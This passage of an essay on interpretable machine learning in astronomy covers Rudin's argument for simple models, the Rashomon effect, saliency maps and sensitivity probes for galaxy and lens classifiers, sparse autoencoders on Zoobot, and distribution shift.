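Another option is to keep the black box and train a simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that if the simpler model reproduced everything the black box computes, people could use it and discard the black box. If it agrees with the black box on only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are. Even if it matched every output, it could misdescribe how the black box works. In the crime data, race correlates with age and criminal history, so an explanation that cites race could predict the outputs of a model that uses only age and history.

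This argument is strong against explanations of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single decisions. Suppose a program would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed $1000 less. Anyone who can run the program can check that statement, which is true even though it couldn't replace the program. Rudin replies that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that such statements don't help a user combine the score with facts the model never received. These are good reasons to want more than this kind of explanation, but they don't make the explanation unfaithful.

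### Why accurate simple models often exist

Rudin's explanation for ties like the one in the FICO data is that finite data rarely single out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε,

where L is the average loss on the data, "best" is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the extra loss one is willing to accept. If L is the error rate, the best model errs on 26% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on 27% or fewer.

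Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, show why a simple, accurate model is likely to exist when enough of the possible models are accurate. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are accurate and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample, the chance that none of them is accurate is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are accurate, that chance rises to about 59%.

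Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. They could all lie far from the accurate ones. Ruling this out requires assuming that every model in the set has a simple model within some distance δ, and that similar models have similar losses. If the loss changes by at most K times the distance between two models, the simple neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher. Any model whose loss is at least Kδ below the limit therefore has a simple neighbour that is also in the set. But these assumptions are hard to check for most methods and datasets, and even if the simple model exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computing. A low loss on the training data also doesn't guarantee a low loss on future cases.

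Some indirect evidence suggests that the assumptions often hold for tables of measurements. Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In all 52, the training error eventually levelled off while the models kept growing more complex. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also gives the rule of thumb that the Rashomon set is probably large if very different algorithms perform about equally well. The FICO results meet that condition. But in the lens challenge, the AUROCs on the space-based images differed widely, so there is less reason to expect a simple model that finds lenses in raw images.

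### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Even when two models are equally accurate, a readable one can reveal a fault that the accuracy score doesn't show. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a neural network that Caruana and his colleagues trained in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. According to Nautilus, a rule-based model learned from the hospital records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications.

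The rule therefore described the records correctly but was dangerous to use for treatment, because a hospital that relied on it to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the care that made it true. Testing on more patients from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so using the rule would have improved a model's score.

Caruana and colleagues concluded that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They could have checked by changing a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But someone would first have had to suspect asthma, and the network might have learned other such patterns that nobody suspected. The readable model showed the rule to people who weren't looking for it, though they still needed medical knowledge to see that it was wrong.

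### Images

Rudin agrees that readability is harder even to define for images. A short rule about pixels, such as "the pixel in row 40, column 62 is bright", means nothing to an astronomer and would stop working if the galaxy moved slightly within the image. The Manchester support vector machine used human-chosen measurements rather than raw pixels, but it ranked the space-based images in the lens challenge much less accurately than the best networks.

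Another approach is to let a network learn its own features but force it to combine them in a readable way. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, called prototypes. Such a network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head resembles one prototype and its throat another. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it matched their colour, texture or background.

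*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (Wu, 2025) applies a related idea to galaxies. An ordinary convolutional network turns each image into 512 numbers, one for each feature it has learned, and combines them into a prediction. Wu's sparse feature network keeps only the four largest numbers for each image and sets the rest to zero, so the prediction is a weighted sum of four features. Because this limit applies during training, the network must concentrate the information it uses for prediction in a few features.

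Wu trained one such network to predict the brightness of four spectral lines emitted by hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Another predicts metallicity, which here means the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas. The reference answers came from spectra, so the networks could in principle find features in the images that no expert had labelled.

Two features were enough to predict metallicity with a typical error of 0.087 dex, a factor of about 1.22. An ordinary network in an earlier study had an error of 0.085 dex, and predicting the average for every galaxy would give about 0.207, so sparsity reduced accuracy very little here. Wu also tried to simplify an ordinary network after training by reducing its 512 features to the two combinations that varied most between galaxies. This gave an error of 0.175 dex, compared with 0.086 for a sparse network limited to two features from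 the start. The result supports Rudin's advice to design models to be readable, although Wu tested only one way of simplifying a model after training.

The result was less favourable for active galactic nuclei, galaxy centres where a black hole is pulling in gas. A simple classifier that used four features from the spectral-line network was right 85% of the time, while a highly tuned ordinary network was right 89% of the time. That is 15 errors per 100 galaxies instead of 11, though Wu calls the results comparable. Part of the gap may exist because the ordinary network was highly tuned, or because Wu's features had been trained to predict spectral lines.

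One of the two metallicity features responds to red galaxies with bright cores, seen face-on, and raises the prediction. The other, Z 256, responds to blue discs seen edge-on and lowers it. A galaxy's metallicity should not depend on the angle from which we see it. Wu attributes the pattern to the survey's optical fibres, which collect light from the metal-poor outskirts of edge-on discs but miss the outskirts of face-on ones. As with asthma, the network had learned a real pattern in the records, but one that came from how people had collected them. Wu could recognise this bias because other astronomers had described it in 2004.

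### Measured and assumed costs

Many discussions of medical AI still take the trade-off for granted. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a 2025 review of AI in surgery, describes simple models as falling short on complex data such as images, and opaque ones as accurate but hard to trust. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) is more careful, accepting that readable models sometimes perform worse and recommending a case-by-case decision. On the FICO data, any loss of accuracy from using a readable model was too small to detect. The losses in performance for active nuclei and in the lens challenge are real, but the models compared differed in more than readability. Isolating the effect of readability would require training the same network on the same galaxies with and without the limit on features.

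Even a small loss of accuracy could matter in a search for lenses, which are so rare that a slightly higher false positive rate adds many false alarms. Wu did not test sparse networks on finding lenses, so their good results on metallicity don't show whether astronomers could use these networks in place of Zoobot.

The figures for sparse networks also measure only how much accuracy is lost by making the final step readable. Many layers of ordinary convolutions still compute the features, and Wu interpreted each feature by looking at the galaxies that activate it most. Those galaxies show that Z 256 responds to blue, edge-on discs, but not whether it depends on the colour, the angle or both. Finding out would require changing one while keeping the other fixed.

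## Experiments on which features galaxy classifiers use

Astronomers have tested what galaxy classifiers rely on by changing individual pixels, or physical properties such as colour and blur, and checking whether the output changes. They have also begun to break down a galaxy network's internal activity into features people can interpret, some of which correspond to nothing in its training labels. They have mostly not yet tested whether the network uses those features.

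### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. To make the simplest kind, a program calculates how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score for "barred galaxy" from 0.700 to 0.702, the pixel's importance is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. For a vanishingly small change, this ratio is the gradient

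L(x) = ∂y/∂x,

where x is the brightness of the pixel and y is the score for the class. The program calculates the gradient for every pixel and plots the results as a heat map.

These maps are usually speckled. Two images that look identical to a person can give very different maps, because the gradient of a network with many layers can jump when pixel values change only slightly. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, calculates the map, repeats this N times with fresh noise and averages the results:

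L̂(x) = (1/N) × [L(x + noise₁) + … + L(x + noise_N)].

Even after averaging, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a lens's score has levelled off near 1, dimming one pixel of its arc will hardly alter the score, even if erasing the whole arc would.

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each map in that layer shows where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to the map's values, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The final map is smoother but coarser than one computed from the pixels. If the last layer has 7 × 7 positions, each one covers about 14 × 14 pixels of an image 100 pixels wide. In Dark Energy Survey images, a block that size could contain the entire ring of a typical lens.

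### Measuring bars from a saliency map

People usually judge saliency maps by eye, but Bhambra, Joachimi and Lahav (2021) found a way to measure their quality in *Explaining deep learning of galaxy morphology with saliency mapping*. They worked with barred galaxies, which have a straight band of stars across the middle of the disc. They trained three networks of different designs on 61,578 Galaxy Zoo images to predict how volunteers' votes would divide among 37 answers, including whether the galaxy has a bar. None of the answers gave a bar's length, but if the "barred" score depends on the bar itself, the bar should stand out in the saliency map and its length should be measurable there.

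For each galaxy, Bhambra and colleagues made SmoothGrad maps from 256 noisy copies of the image. A short program discarded the least important pixels, raising the cut-off until the remaining pixels lay close to a straight line or fewer than 40 were left. The program then used the greatest distance between any two remaining pixels as the length of the bar. For comparison, the researchers had a catalogue of 3,150 bars that volunteers had measured by drawing lines on the images. Volunteers' measurements of the same bar differed by about 17%.

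On 2,100 of these galaxies, the average length from the three networks had a correlation of 0.76 with the volunteers' measurements. Bhambra and colleagues also trained a network to predict bar lengths directly. Its correlation was only 0.59 and its typical error was about a quarter larger, but it had only about 2,500 measured galaxies to learn from. They decided not to equalise the amounts of data because they see not needing a specialised dataset as an advantage of saliency maps. Their method still needed some measured bars, because they used the other 1,050 galaxies in the catalogue to choose among 200 combinations of settings for the noise and the cut-offs.

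The correlation of 0.76 is good evidence that the pixels behind the "barred" score lie mostly along the bar. Some of the remaining error may come from the measuring program rather than the maps. The program tested for straightness with a correlation coefficient, which is close to zero for a horizontal or vertical line. Bars at those angles would therefore fail the test however straight they were, and the program would keep discarding pixels until fewer than 40 remained.

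The maps also showed which parts of a galaxy the networks use to recognise bars. In one galaxy, the important pixels formed two blobs on either side of the centre and didn't include the bright central bulge. Bhambra and colleagues explain this by noting that galaxies without bars have bulges too, so a bulge doesn't help to identify a bar. In another galaxy, which is tilted in the image, the map highlighted the whole galaxy, and the program greatly overestimated the bar's length. This mistake would not have been visible from the "barred" score alone, which looked correct.

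In 8% of the Galaxy Zoo images, the networks and the volunteers disagreed about whether the galaxy had any visible structure. Bhambra and colleagues show two of these cases and side with the networks in both. In the first, most volunteers reported structure, but the networks favoured a smooth galaxy and the map showed only a slight concentration in the centre. In the second, the volunteers favoured a smooth galaxy, but the map picked out what looks like a ring or a lane of dust. Bhambra and colleagues can only guess why the volunteers voted as they did. Asking about many galaxies on the Galaxy Zoo forum would take far too long, and the people who voted might not reply, so in practice volunteers can be harder to question than a network. Two chosen examples also cannot show how often the networks are right when they disagree with the volunteers.

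### Maps that look right

Most features of galaxies are harder to measure than a bar, so researchers often choose a saliency method by judging which maps look most sensible. *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods* (Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods this way, using a network that sorts radio galaxies into two classes. Radio galaxies emit jets of material that shine at radio wavelengths. FRI galaxies are brightest near the centre, with jets that fade outwards, while FRII galaxies are brightest at their outer edges. The dataset contained 770 images, and the published comparison shows the maps for three galaxies of each class.

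Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ performed best. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, while Score-CAM weights the maps in the last layer by their effect on the score instead of by gradients. All three highlighted the centres of FRI galaxies and the outer regions of FRII galaxies, as the class definitions would suggest. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave noisy maps, and most of the other methods highlighted entire columns of pixels. Bhambra and colleagues had success using SmoothGrad on bars, but they had tuned it, averaged it over three networks and applied it to a different kind of image, which may explain the difference.

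Atemkeng and colleagues rated a map highly if it marked the features astronomers already use to tell the classes apart. This is reasonable for choosing a clear illustration, but it cannot reveal an unexpected feature. Suppose the network relied on a fault that affected whole columns of pixels. A method that correctly highlighted those columns would be rated lower than one that highlighted the bright lobes regardless. We can't tell from the six galaxies whether this happened. Atemkeng and colleagues recommend that future comparisons also include quantitative measures.

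In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its output should change drastically. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. But those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back from the score to the pixels, still showed a crisp outline of the object after the upper layers had become random. Such a map is closer to a drawing of the picture's edges than to an explanation of the score. On a galaxy, it could trace the spiral arms even if the network ignored them.

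Bhambra and colleagues had rejected guided backpropagation for a different reason, which was that it doesn't isolate the important parts of an image well enough. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but the map could still be wrong about which pixels matter.

### Changing one physical property at a time

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the classifier. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of simulated lenses, and the maps highlighted the central galaxy and the ring around it. The maps might have looked the same whether the network relied on the ring's shape, its blue colour or the sharpness of its edges. This matters because a network that relies on blue will miss red arcs, and one that relies on sharpness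 will miss blurred ones.

Jacobs and colleagues therefore tested such properties directly, using a method they call a sensitivity probe. It requires only the network's scores and a set of test images with known answers. For each image, they recorded the score for the correct class, so a lens with a lens score of 0.9 counted as 0.9, and a non-lens with a lens score of 0.2 counted as 0.8. They then divided the images into groups according to some property p, such as the size of the ring, and calculated the average for each group:

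⟨s⟩ₚ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N,

where N, the number of images in the group, was usually a few hundred. Other properties can't be looked up in a catalogue. For these, they altered every image by a small amount, averaged the scores, and repeated this with larger and larger alterations. If the average changes as p changes, the network is sensitive to that property.

Jacobs and colleagues probed two networks that had helped astronomers find about 500 good lens candidates in the Dark Energy Survey. Both had trained on about 150,000 simulated lenses, made by adding artificial arcs to photographs of real elliptical galaxies. The networks differed in their examples of non-lenses. Network A trained on the same kind of elliptical galaxies without the arcs, so only the arc reliably separated the classes. Network B trained on objects picked at random from the survey, including spirals, mergers and stars.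 It had to learn to distinguish arcs from spiral arms, but it could also classify many objects correctly by recognising large elliptical galaxies, since all of its lenses contained one.

**Colour.** Both networks depend on colour, which is an object's relative brightness through each of the survey camera's filters. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by multiplying the brightness in each filter by a separate random factor, which averaged 1 and varied more as the test went on. The average score for lenses stayed above 0.9 until the typical variation exceeded 20%. At about 50%, accuracy on an equal mixture of lenses and non-lenses had fallen from nearly 100% to about 75%.

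This makes physical sense, because a typical lens is a red elliptical galaxy with a blue, star-forming galaxy behind it. But all the artificial arcs had the colours of star-forming galaxies, so the networks may give low scores to real lenses with red arcs. The test doesn't show whether they do, because the random factors tint the lens and the arc together and can produce colours that no galaxy has. Finding out would require simulating lenses with realistic red arcs and checking how the networks score them.

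The Einstein radius is the radius of the ring that a lens forms when the two galaxies line up exactly. It made almost no difference to the average score the two networks gave 10,723 simulated lenses with radii between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds. One network's score showed no clear trend, and the other's changed by only about 1.2 percentage points per arcsecond. This was reassuring because the training set had more small rings than large ones, which could have made the networks worse at finding large ones. The test didn't cover rings smaller than 1 arcsecond, which are among those that human inspectors of the same survey tend to miss.

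Jacobs and colleagues also blacked out rings of pixels at different distances from the centre. The average score for lenses fell the most, to about 0.75, when they removed the light between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds, which is about where arcs in this survey typically lie. The same treatment did not change the scores of non-lenses, which suggests that the networks identify a non-lens by the absence of an arc. It also makes it unlikely that the networks were treating the black ring as an arc.

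This experiment allowed a direct check on Grad-CAM, a saliency method. When Jacobs and colleagues blacked out a growing disc in the centre instead of a ring, network A's average score for lenses fell to 0.85 at a radius of 0.9 arcseconds and to 0.12 at 2 arcseconds, so nearly everything the network needed was within 2 arcseconds of the centre. Grad-CAM maps of two lenses had marked a region several arcseconds across as highly important. This compares an average over many lenses with maps of only two, but the coarse last layer would explain why Grad-CAM spread the importance too widely.

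### Why sharper images got lower scores

In the training simulations, the point spread function, which describes the blur, was about 1 arcsecond wide, to match early images from the survey. Jacobs and colleagues tested the networks on new simulations with blur between 0.6 and 3 times that width. Both networks did worse when the blur was wider, as expected, since blur removes information. The most troubling result was that they also did worse when it was narrower, even though a sharper image contains more information about the arc and would make the lens easier for a person to recognise.

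This mattered in practice because the real search had used later images with a blur of only about 0.8 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the search may well have missed several lenses as a result. Counting them would require an independent list of the lenses in the survey. Tests on held-out simulations would not have revealed the problem, because those simulations had the same blur as the training set. Once people know about such a weakness, they can address it by training on images with a wider range of blur.

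The probe also distinguished two networks that both classified unaltered test images almost perfectly. As Jacobs and colleagues added random noise, network A's scores for lenses and non-lenses moved towards 0.5, while network B's moved towards "not a lens". When they smeared whole images instead, network A became increasingly likely to label an ordinary galaxy as a lens, while network B's scores for ordinary galaxies settled at around 0.5. Jacobs and colleagues infer that network A had learned exactly what its elliptical galaxies looked like and gave a higher lens score to anything that looked different. Because lenses are so rare, network B's tendency to reject noisy images is more useful in a search, even though it will lose some real lenses.

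Results like these help astronomers estimate the selection function, which is the probability that a search finds an object with given properties. They need it to infer how many lenses exist from how many they have found. Network A's scores fell markedly when the background galaxy was fainter than magnitude 21.5 in green light (higher magnitudes mean fainter objects). At a threshold of 0.9, it was unlikely to find many lenses with a background galaxy fainter than 22. Without the probe, astronomers might have concluded from the shortage of faint arcs in their catalogue that such arcs are rare in the universe.

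The figures come almost entirely from simulations, but Jacobs and colleagues also repeated the colour, blur and noise tests on 116 real lens candidates. Changing the colours had a strong effect there too, though the scores varied too much for a precise estimate. A mild blur raised network A's scores for these candidates, but it also raised its scores for non-lenses.

A bigger limitation is that someone has to choose the properties in advance. Jacobs and colleagues found the problem with sharp images because they thought to test blur. If a network relied on something no one had listed, such as a pattern left by the software that combines the exposures, the probe would not find it. They also tested one property at a time, so they could have missed a weakness that appears only when, say, an arc is both red and faint. Averages over hundreds of images also explain little about a single one. Jacobs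 and colleagues write that in many cases they still cannot easily understand why a false positive got a high score. Lines and colleagues had the same difficulty with Zoobot's image 92.

### Finding features nobody thought to test

One way around this is to look inside the network for candidate features and then test them on images. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives an example from everyday photographs. An activation atlas is a set of generated pictures that show what different combinations of neurons respond to. An atlas of a network that distinguished frying pans from woks showed the expected differences in shape, but it also linked noodles with woks. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of pictures of frying pans, the network changed its answer 45% of the time. This confirmed that the network used a feature that people probably wouldn't have thought to test without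 the atlas.

In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for such unlisted features in galaxy networks. One of these networks was a version of Zoobot that predicts Galaxy Zoo votes on Euclid images. Before its final step, Zoobot converts each image into 640 numbers. Each number may reflect several properties of the galaxy, and a single property may affect many of the numbers.

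A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a small selection of features. Each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ, which is itself a list of 640 numbers, and a strength hⱼ that differs from image to image. If x stands for Zoobot's numbers for an image, the rebuilt version is

x̂ = d₀ + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ,

where d₀ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that calculates the strengths, to make x̂ as close as possible to x. The autoencoder may choose from a large number of features, but in Wu and Walmsley's version only about 64 could be active in a typical image. The hope is that the cheapest way to describe a galaxy under this limit is to give each common property a feature of its own.

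Suppose a network produced only two numbers per image, and that bars pushed them in the direction (1, 1), rings in the direction (1, −1) and dust in the direction (0, 1). A galaxy with the numbers (2, 2) can then be described by the bar feature alone, at strength 2, and one with (0, 3) by the dust feature alone, at strength 3. The older method of principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the images differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. With two numbers per image, PCA can find only two directions. If these were the bar and ring directions, PCA would have to describe dust as half a bar minus half a ring.

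An autoencoder with many features to spare may split a useful one, such as "spiral", into dozens of narrow variants. To discourage this, Wu and Walmsley arranged the features in nested groups. Each group, starting with the first 64 features, must rebuild the numbers as well as it can on its own, so the broadest features tend to end up in the first group. Unlike the sparse feature networks that Wu had built earlier, this method leaves the original classifier unchanged.

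### Comparing the features with Galaxy Zoo labels

To test whether the features were meaningful, Wu and Walmsley correlated each one with the volunteers' votes for every Galaxy Zoo answer and kept the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign. They then averaged these correlations over the top features, which were the most frequently active ones for the autoencoder and those that accounted for the most variation for PCA. They also studied a network trained without labels on 3 million Euclid images to fill in the 90% of each image that had been hidden.

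| Features | Zoobot | Network trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, top 5 | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 5 | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| PCA, top 64 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 64 | 0.296 | 0.523 |
| Expected from random features | 0.041 | 0.007 |

The autoencoder matched the volunteers' categories better than PCA did over the top 64 features of Zoobot, but PCA did better over the top five. PCA's first component, with a correlation of about 0.87, separates smooth galaxies from those with discs or other structure, which is also the first distinction volunteers are asked to make in Galaxy Zoo. Later components are much harder to interpret, and those after about the thirtieth are unidentifiable. When Wu and Walmsley left out that first question, the correlations fell slightly, but the pattern stayed the same.

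In the network trained without labels, the autoencoder did better in both comparisons, and the correlations over the top 64 features were much higher than Zoobot's. But most of the strongest matches were with labels for faults in the image, such as glare from a bright star, so the higher correlations with human labels do not by themselves show that this network learned more about the shapes of galaxies. Wu and Walmsley suspect that the network had to represent these faults to fill them in.

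A low correlation is also ambiguous. Wu and Walmsley note that a feature the Galaxy Zoo labels can't predict may be a new discovery or a jumble of unrelated things. Some of the autoencoder's features for Zoobot responded to things that Galaxy Zoo has no category for. One picked out dust lanes, the dark bands that cross some discs seen edge-on, and another picked out elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. If these features are what they appear to be, Zoobot had represented properties of galaxies that its labels didn't cover. Other features remained hard to interpret even after people had looked at the galaxies that activated them. Someone has to judge each feature by looking at the images, so astronomers could easily class an unfamiliar one as unreadable.

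The comparison with random features is a weak test, because almost any number calculated from a galaxy image will correlate somewhat with the votes. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about an object's size and brightness. A stricter comparison would train the autoencoder on a randomised copy of Zoobot, much as Adebayo and colleagues used randomised networks to test saliency maps. Features that appeared only in the trained network would be more likely to reflect something it had learned.

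Even then, a correlation would not show that Zoobot uses a feature. A feature might correlate with votes for spiral arms because it responds to blue light, which is common in spirals. If it does respond to the arms, the last part of the network still might not use it. To find out, one could subtract the feature's contribution, hⱼdⱼ, from the 640 numbers, pass the result to the last part of Zoobot and see which answers changed. Wu and Walmsley did not report such a test. Their top 64 features also accounted for only about 83% of the variation in Zoobot's numbers, and Zoobot might use something in the rest.

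An earlier experiment shows why skipping this step is risky. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), researchers at DeepMind deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups. Some neurons were easy to interpret because they responded to a single class, such as cats, but deleting them made little difference to performance. This shows that how easy a neuron is to interpret is a poor guide to its importance, though the networks may still have been using these neurons, since others may have served the same function.

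### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that individual neurons were too muddled to study. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies everyday photographs, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, and so pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) therefore applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of that network and showed a readable feature from each.

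In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected this explanation, which he had helped to develop. He argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a single thing, a V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely unreadable, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design. In a network with later design improvements but the same training data and number of neurons, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

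His argument therefore applies directly to image classifiers, though he makes it about everyday photographs, and galaxies may be different. People have words for most of what appears in a photograph of a street or a kitchen. A neuron that responded to an unfamiliar arrangement of gas and dust would be harder to name, even if it responded to nothing else. It would be easy to start checking, because the 640 numbers that Wu and Walmsley took from Zoobot are few enough for people to examine one by one, without an autoencoder.

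Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also switched neurons off to test their interpretations, the step missing from the work on Euclid galaxies. But their result concerns language and doesn't show that neurons in an image network behave the same way.

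Researchers disagree about how much has changed. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, whereas his 2023 project could interpret only about 2% of neurons in an older model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. "V shape" describes well what cats' faces and car fronts have in common, but a broad enough description would fit almost any two pictures. A stricter test would be to predict the neuron's response to new shapes before showing them to the network.

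According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that knowing part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, because its effect can depend on which other neurons are active. In a lens finder, for example, a neuron for curved blue streaks might raise the lens score when a neuron for red ellipticals is also active, and lower it when a neuron for spiral discs is. Explaining a score would then require knowing how the later layers combine the three neurons, as well as what each one detects.

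Astronomers can investigate a particular error before this debate is settled. In image 92, for example, they could cover the elongated galaxy with background sky and run Zoobot again. If the score stayed high, the network must have been responding to something else.

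## Tests on data unlike the training data

Covering part of an image and running the network again, as one could do with image 92, tests what the network relies on. An ordinary test score can't show this, because it only measures how many answers are right. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of spirals and ellipticals, and 98% of the spirals are blue and 98% of the ellipticals are red. A rule that classifies every blue galaxy as a spiral and every red one as an elliptical scores 98%. A rule based on shape might also score 98%, if 2% of the galaxies of each type are too small or faint to show their structure. The two rules would still have equal scores if they were tested on more galaxies from the same sample.

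Now suppose astronomers use the rules on a new sample in which 40% of the spirals are red. The shape rule still scores 98%, but the colour rule falls to

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 79%.

The original sample did contain evidence of the problem. Out of 10,000 labelled galaxies, 100 would be red spirals, and the colour rule would get every one of them wrong. Someone who knew that the rule used colour could have scored those 100 separately, but anyone else would see only that both rules made 200 errors. Even someone who knew the feature couldn't have predicted the figure of 79% from that alone, because it also depends on how common red spirals are in the new sample.

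Researchers call a feature like colour in this example a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Ntampaka, Ho and Nord (2021), in *Building Trustworthy Machine Learning Models for Astronomy*, retell a well-known case in which a classifier recognised horses in everyday photographs by the copyright stamp of a photographer who specialised in them. When researchers pasted the stamp onto a picture of a red car, the classifier labelled it a horse. The classifier's answers had looked excellent, and the researchers found the shortcut by investigating how it reached them. In most of the cases below, by contrast, new data exposed the failure and the explanation came later, if at all.

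### A limit on the error

There is a mathematical limit on how badly a rule can do when the data change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied rules that sort inputs into two classes. They call the labelled data the source and the new data the target, and they proved that every rule a learning method could choose satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

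(The full version adds a term for estimating d from a limited number of examples.)

An ordinary held-out test measures the source error. The divergence, d, measures how differently the available rules behave on the two data sets. Any two rules disagree on some share of galaxies in the source and some share in the target. The largest difference between those shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single rule achieves.

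Suppose the colour rule and the shape rule are the only ones available, and that they never get the same galaxy wrong. They disagree on 4% of the old sample. In the new one, the colour rule is wrong about 21% of galaxies and the shape rule about 2%, so they disagree on 23%, which makes ½d 19 percentage points. The shape rule errs on 2% of each sample, so λ is 4%. The limit is therefore 2 + 19 + 4 = 25% for both rules, although the colour rule's real error is 21% and the shape rule's is only 2%. We can conclude from the theorem that some available rule may fail, but not whether the network has learned that rule.

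Estimating d doesn't require labels, because it depends on how often two rules disagree, which can be counted without knowing which rule is right. In practice, researchers train another classifier to tell which data set an image came from. If that classifier does no better than chance, they take d to be small. If it is always right, ½d is 1, and the theorem permits an error of 100%.

λ does require labels in the new data, because it includes the error there. Unlabelled images could reveal that the new sample has more red galaxies, but not whether any available rule still classifies them correctly. Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that some rule does well on both data sets, and they point out that without one, nobody can expect to learn a good target classifier from source data alone. Where experts can label some of the new images, they can check this assumption. Where they can't, anyone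 who trusts the classifier has to take it on faith.

### Galaxies seen by another telescope

In *Transfer learning for galaxy morphology from one survey to another*, Domínguez Sánchez, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2018) trained three networks on the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which supplied the original Galaxy Zoo images, and tested them on the Dark Energy Survey, whose images are sharper and show fainter detail. Each network answered one yes-or-no question. The reference answers were volunteers' votes on galaxies where most volunteers agreed. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of "yes" galaxies it found.

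| Question | SDSS images | Dark Energy Survey, no retraining | Dark Energy Survey, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a disc or other features? | 97% (93%) | 81% (48%) | 95% (95%) |
| Is it edge-on? | 96% (98%) | 93% (91%) | 95% (96%) |
| Does it have a bar? | 96% (76%) | 95% (57%) | 95% (89%) |

The bar network's accuracy was about the same after the move, but accuracy is a poor measure here because only 61 of the 1768 galaxies in that test had bars. A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 97%. Only 35% of the galaxies that the network called barred actually had bars.

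Retraining took 500 labelled galaxies for each of the first two questions and 300 for bars, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for the original networks. The earlier training still helped, since a network trained only on the 500 new galaxies reached 85% on the disc question, ten points less than the retrained one. The result for bars is less certain because the final test included only nine barred galaxies, of which the network identified eight.

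Part of the fall on the disc question came from the threshold. The old network did best on the new images when a score of 0.1, rather than 0.5, counted as a disc, so it could still separate many of the galaxies but was giving discs lower scores. Domínguez Sánchez and colleagues did not identify the feature responsible, but they could repair the network without knowing it because they had labels for the new survey. Sharper images had also lowered scores in a lens search, so one might have expected some trouble here, but probably not that the disc network would lose half its discs while the edge-on network barely changed.

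### Adapting without new labels

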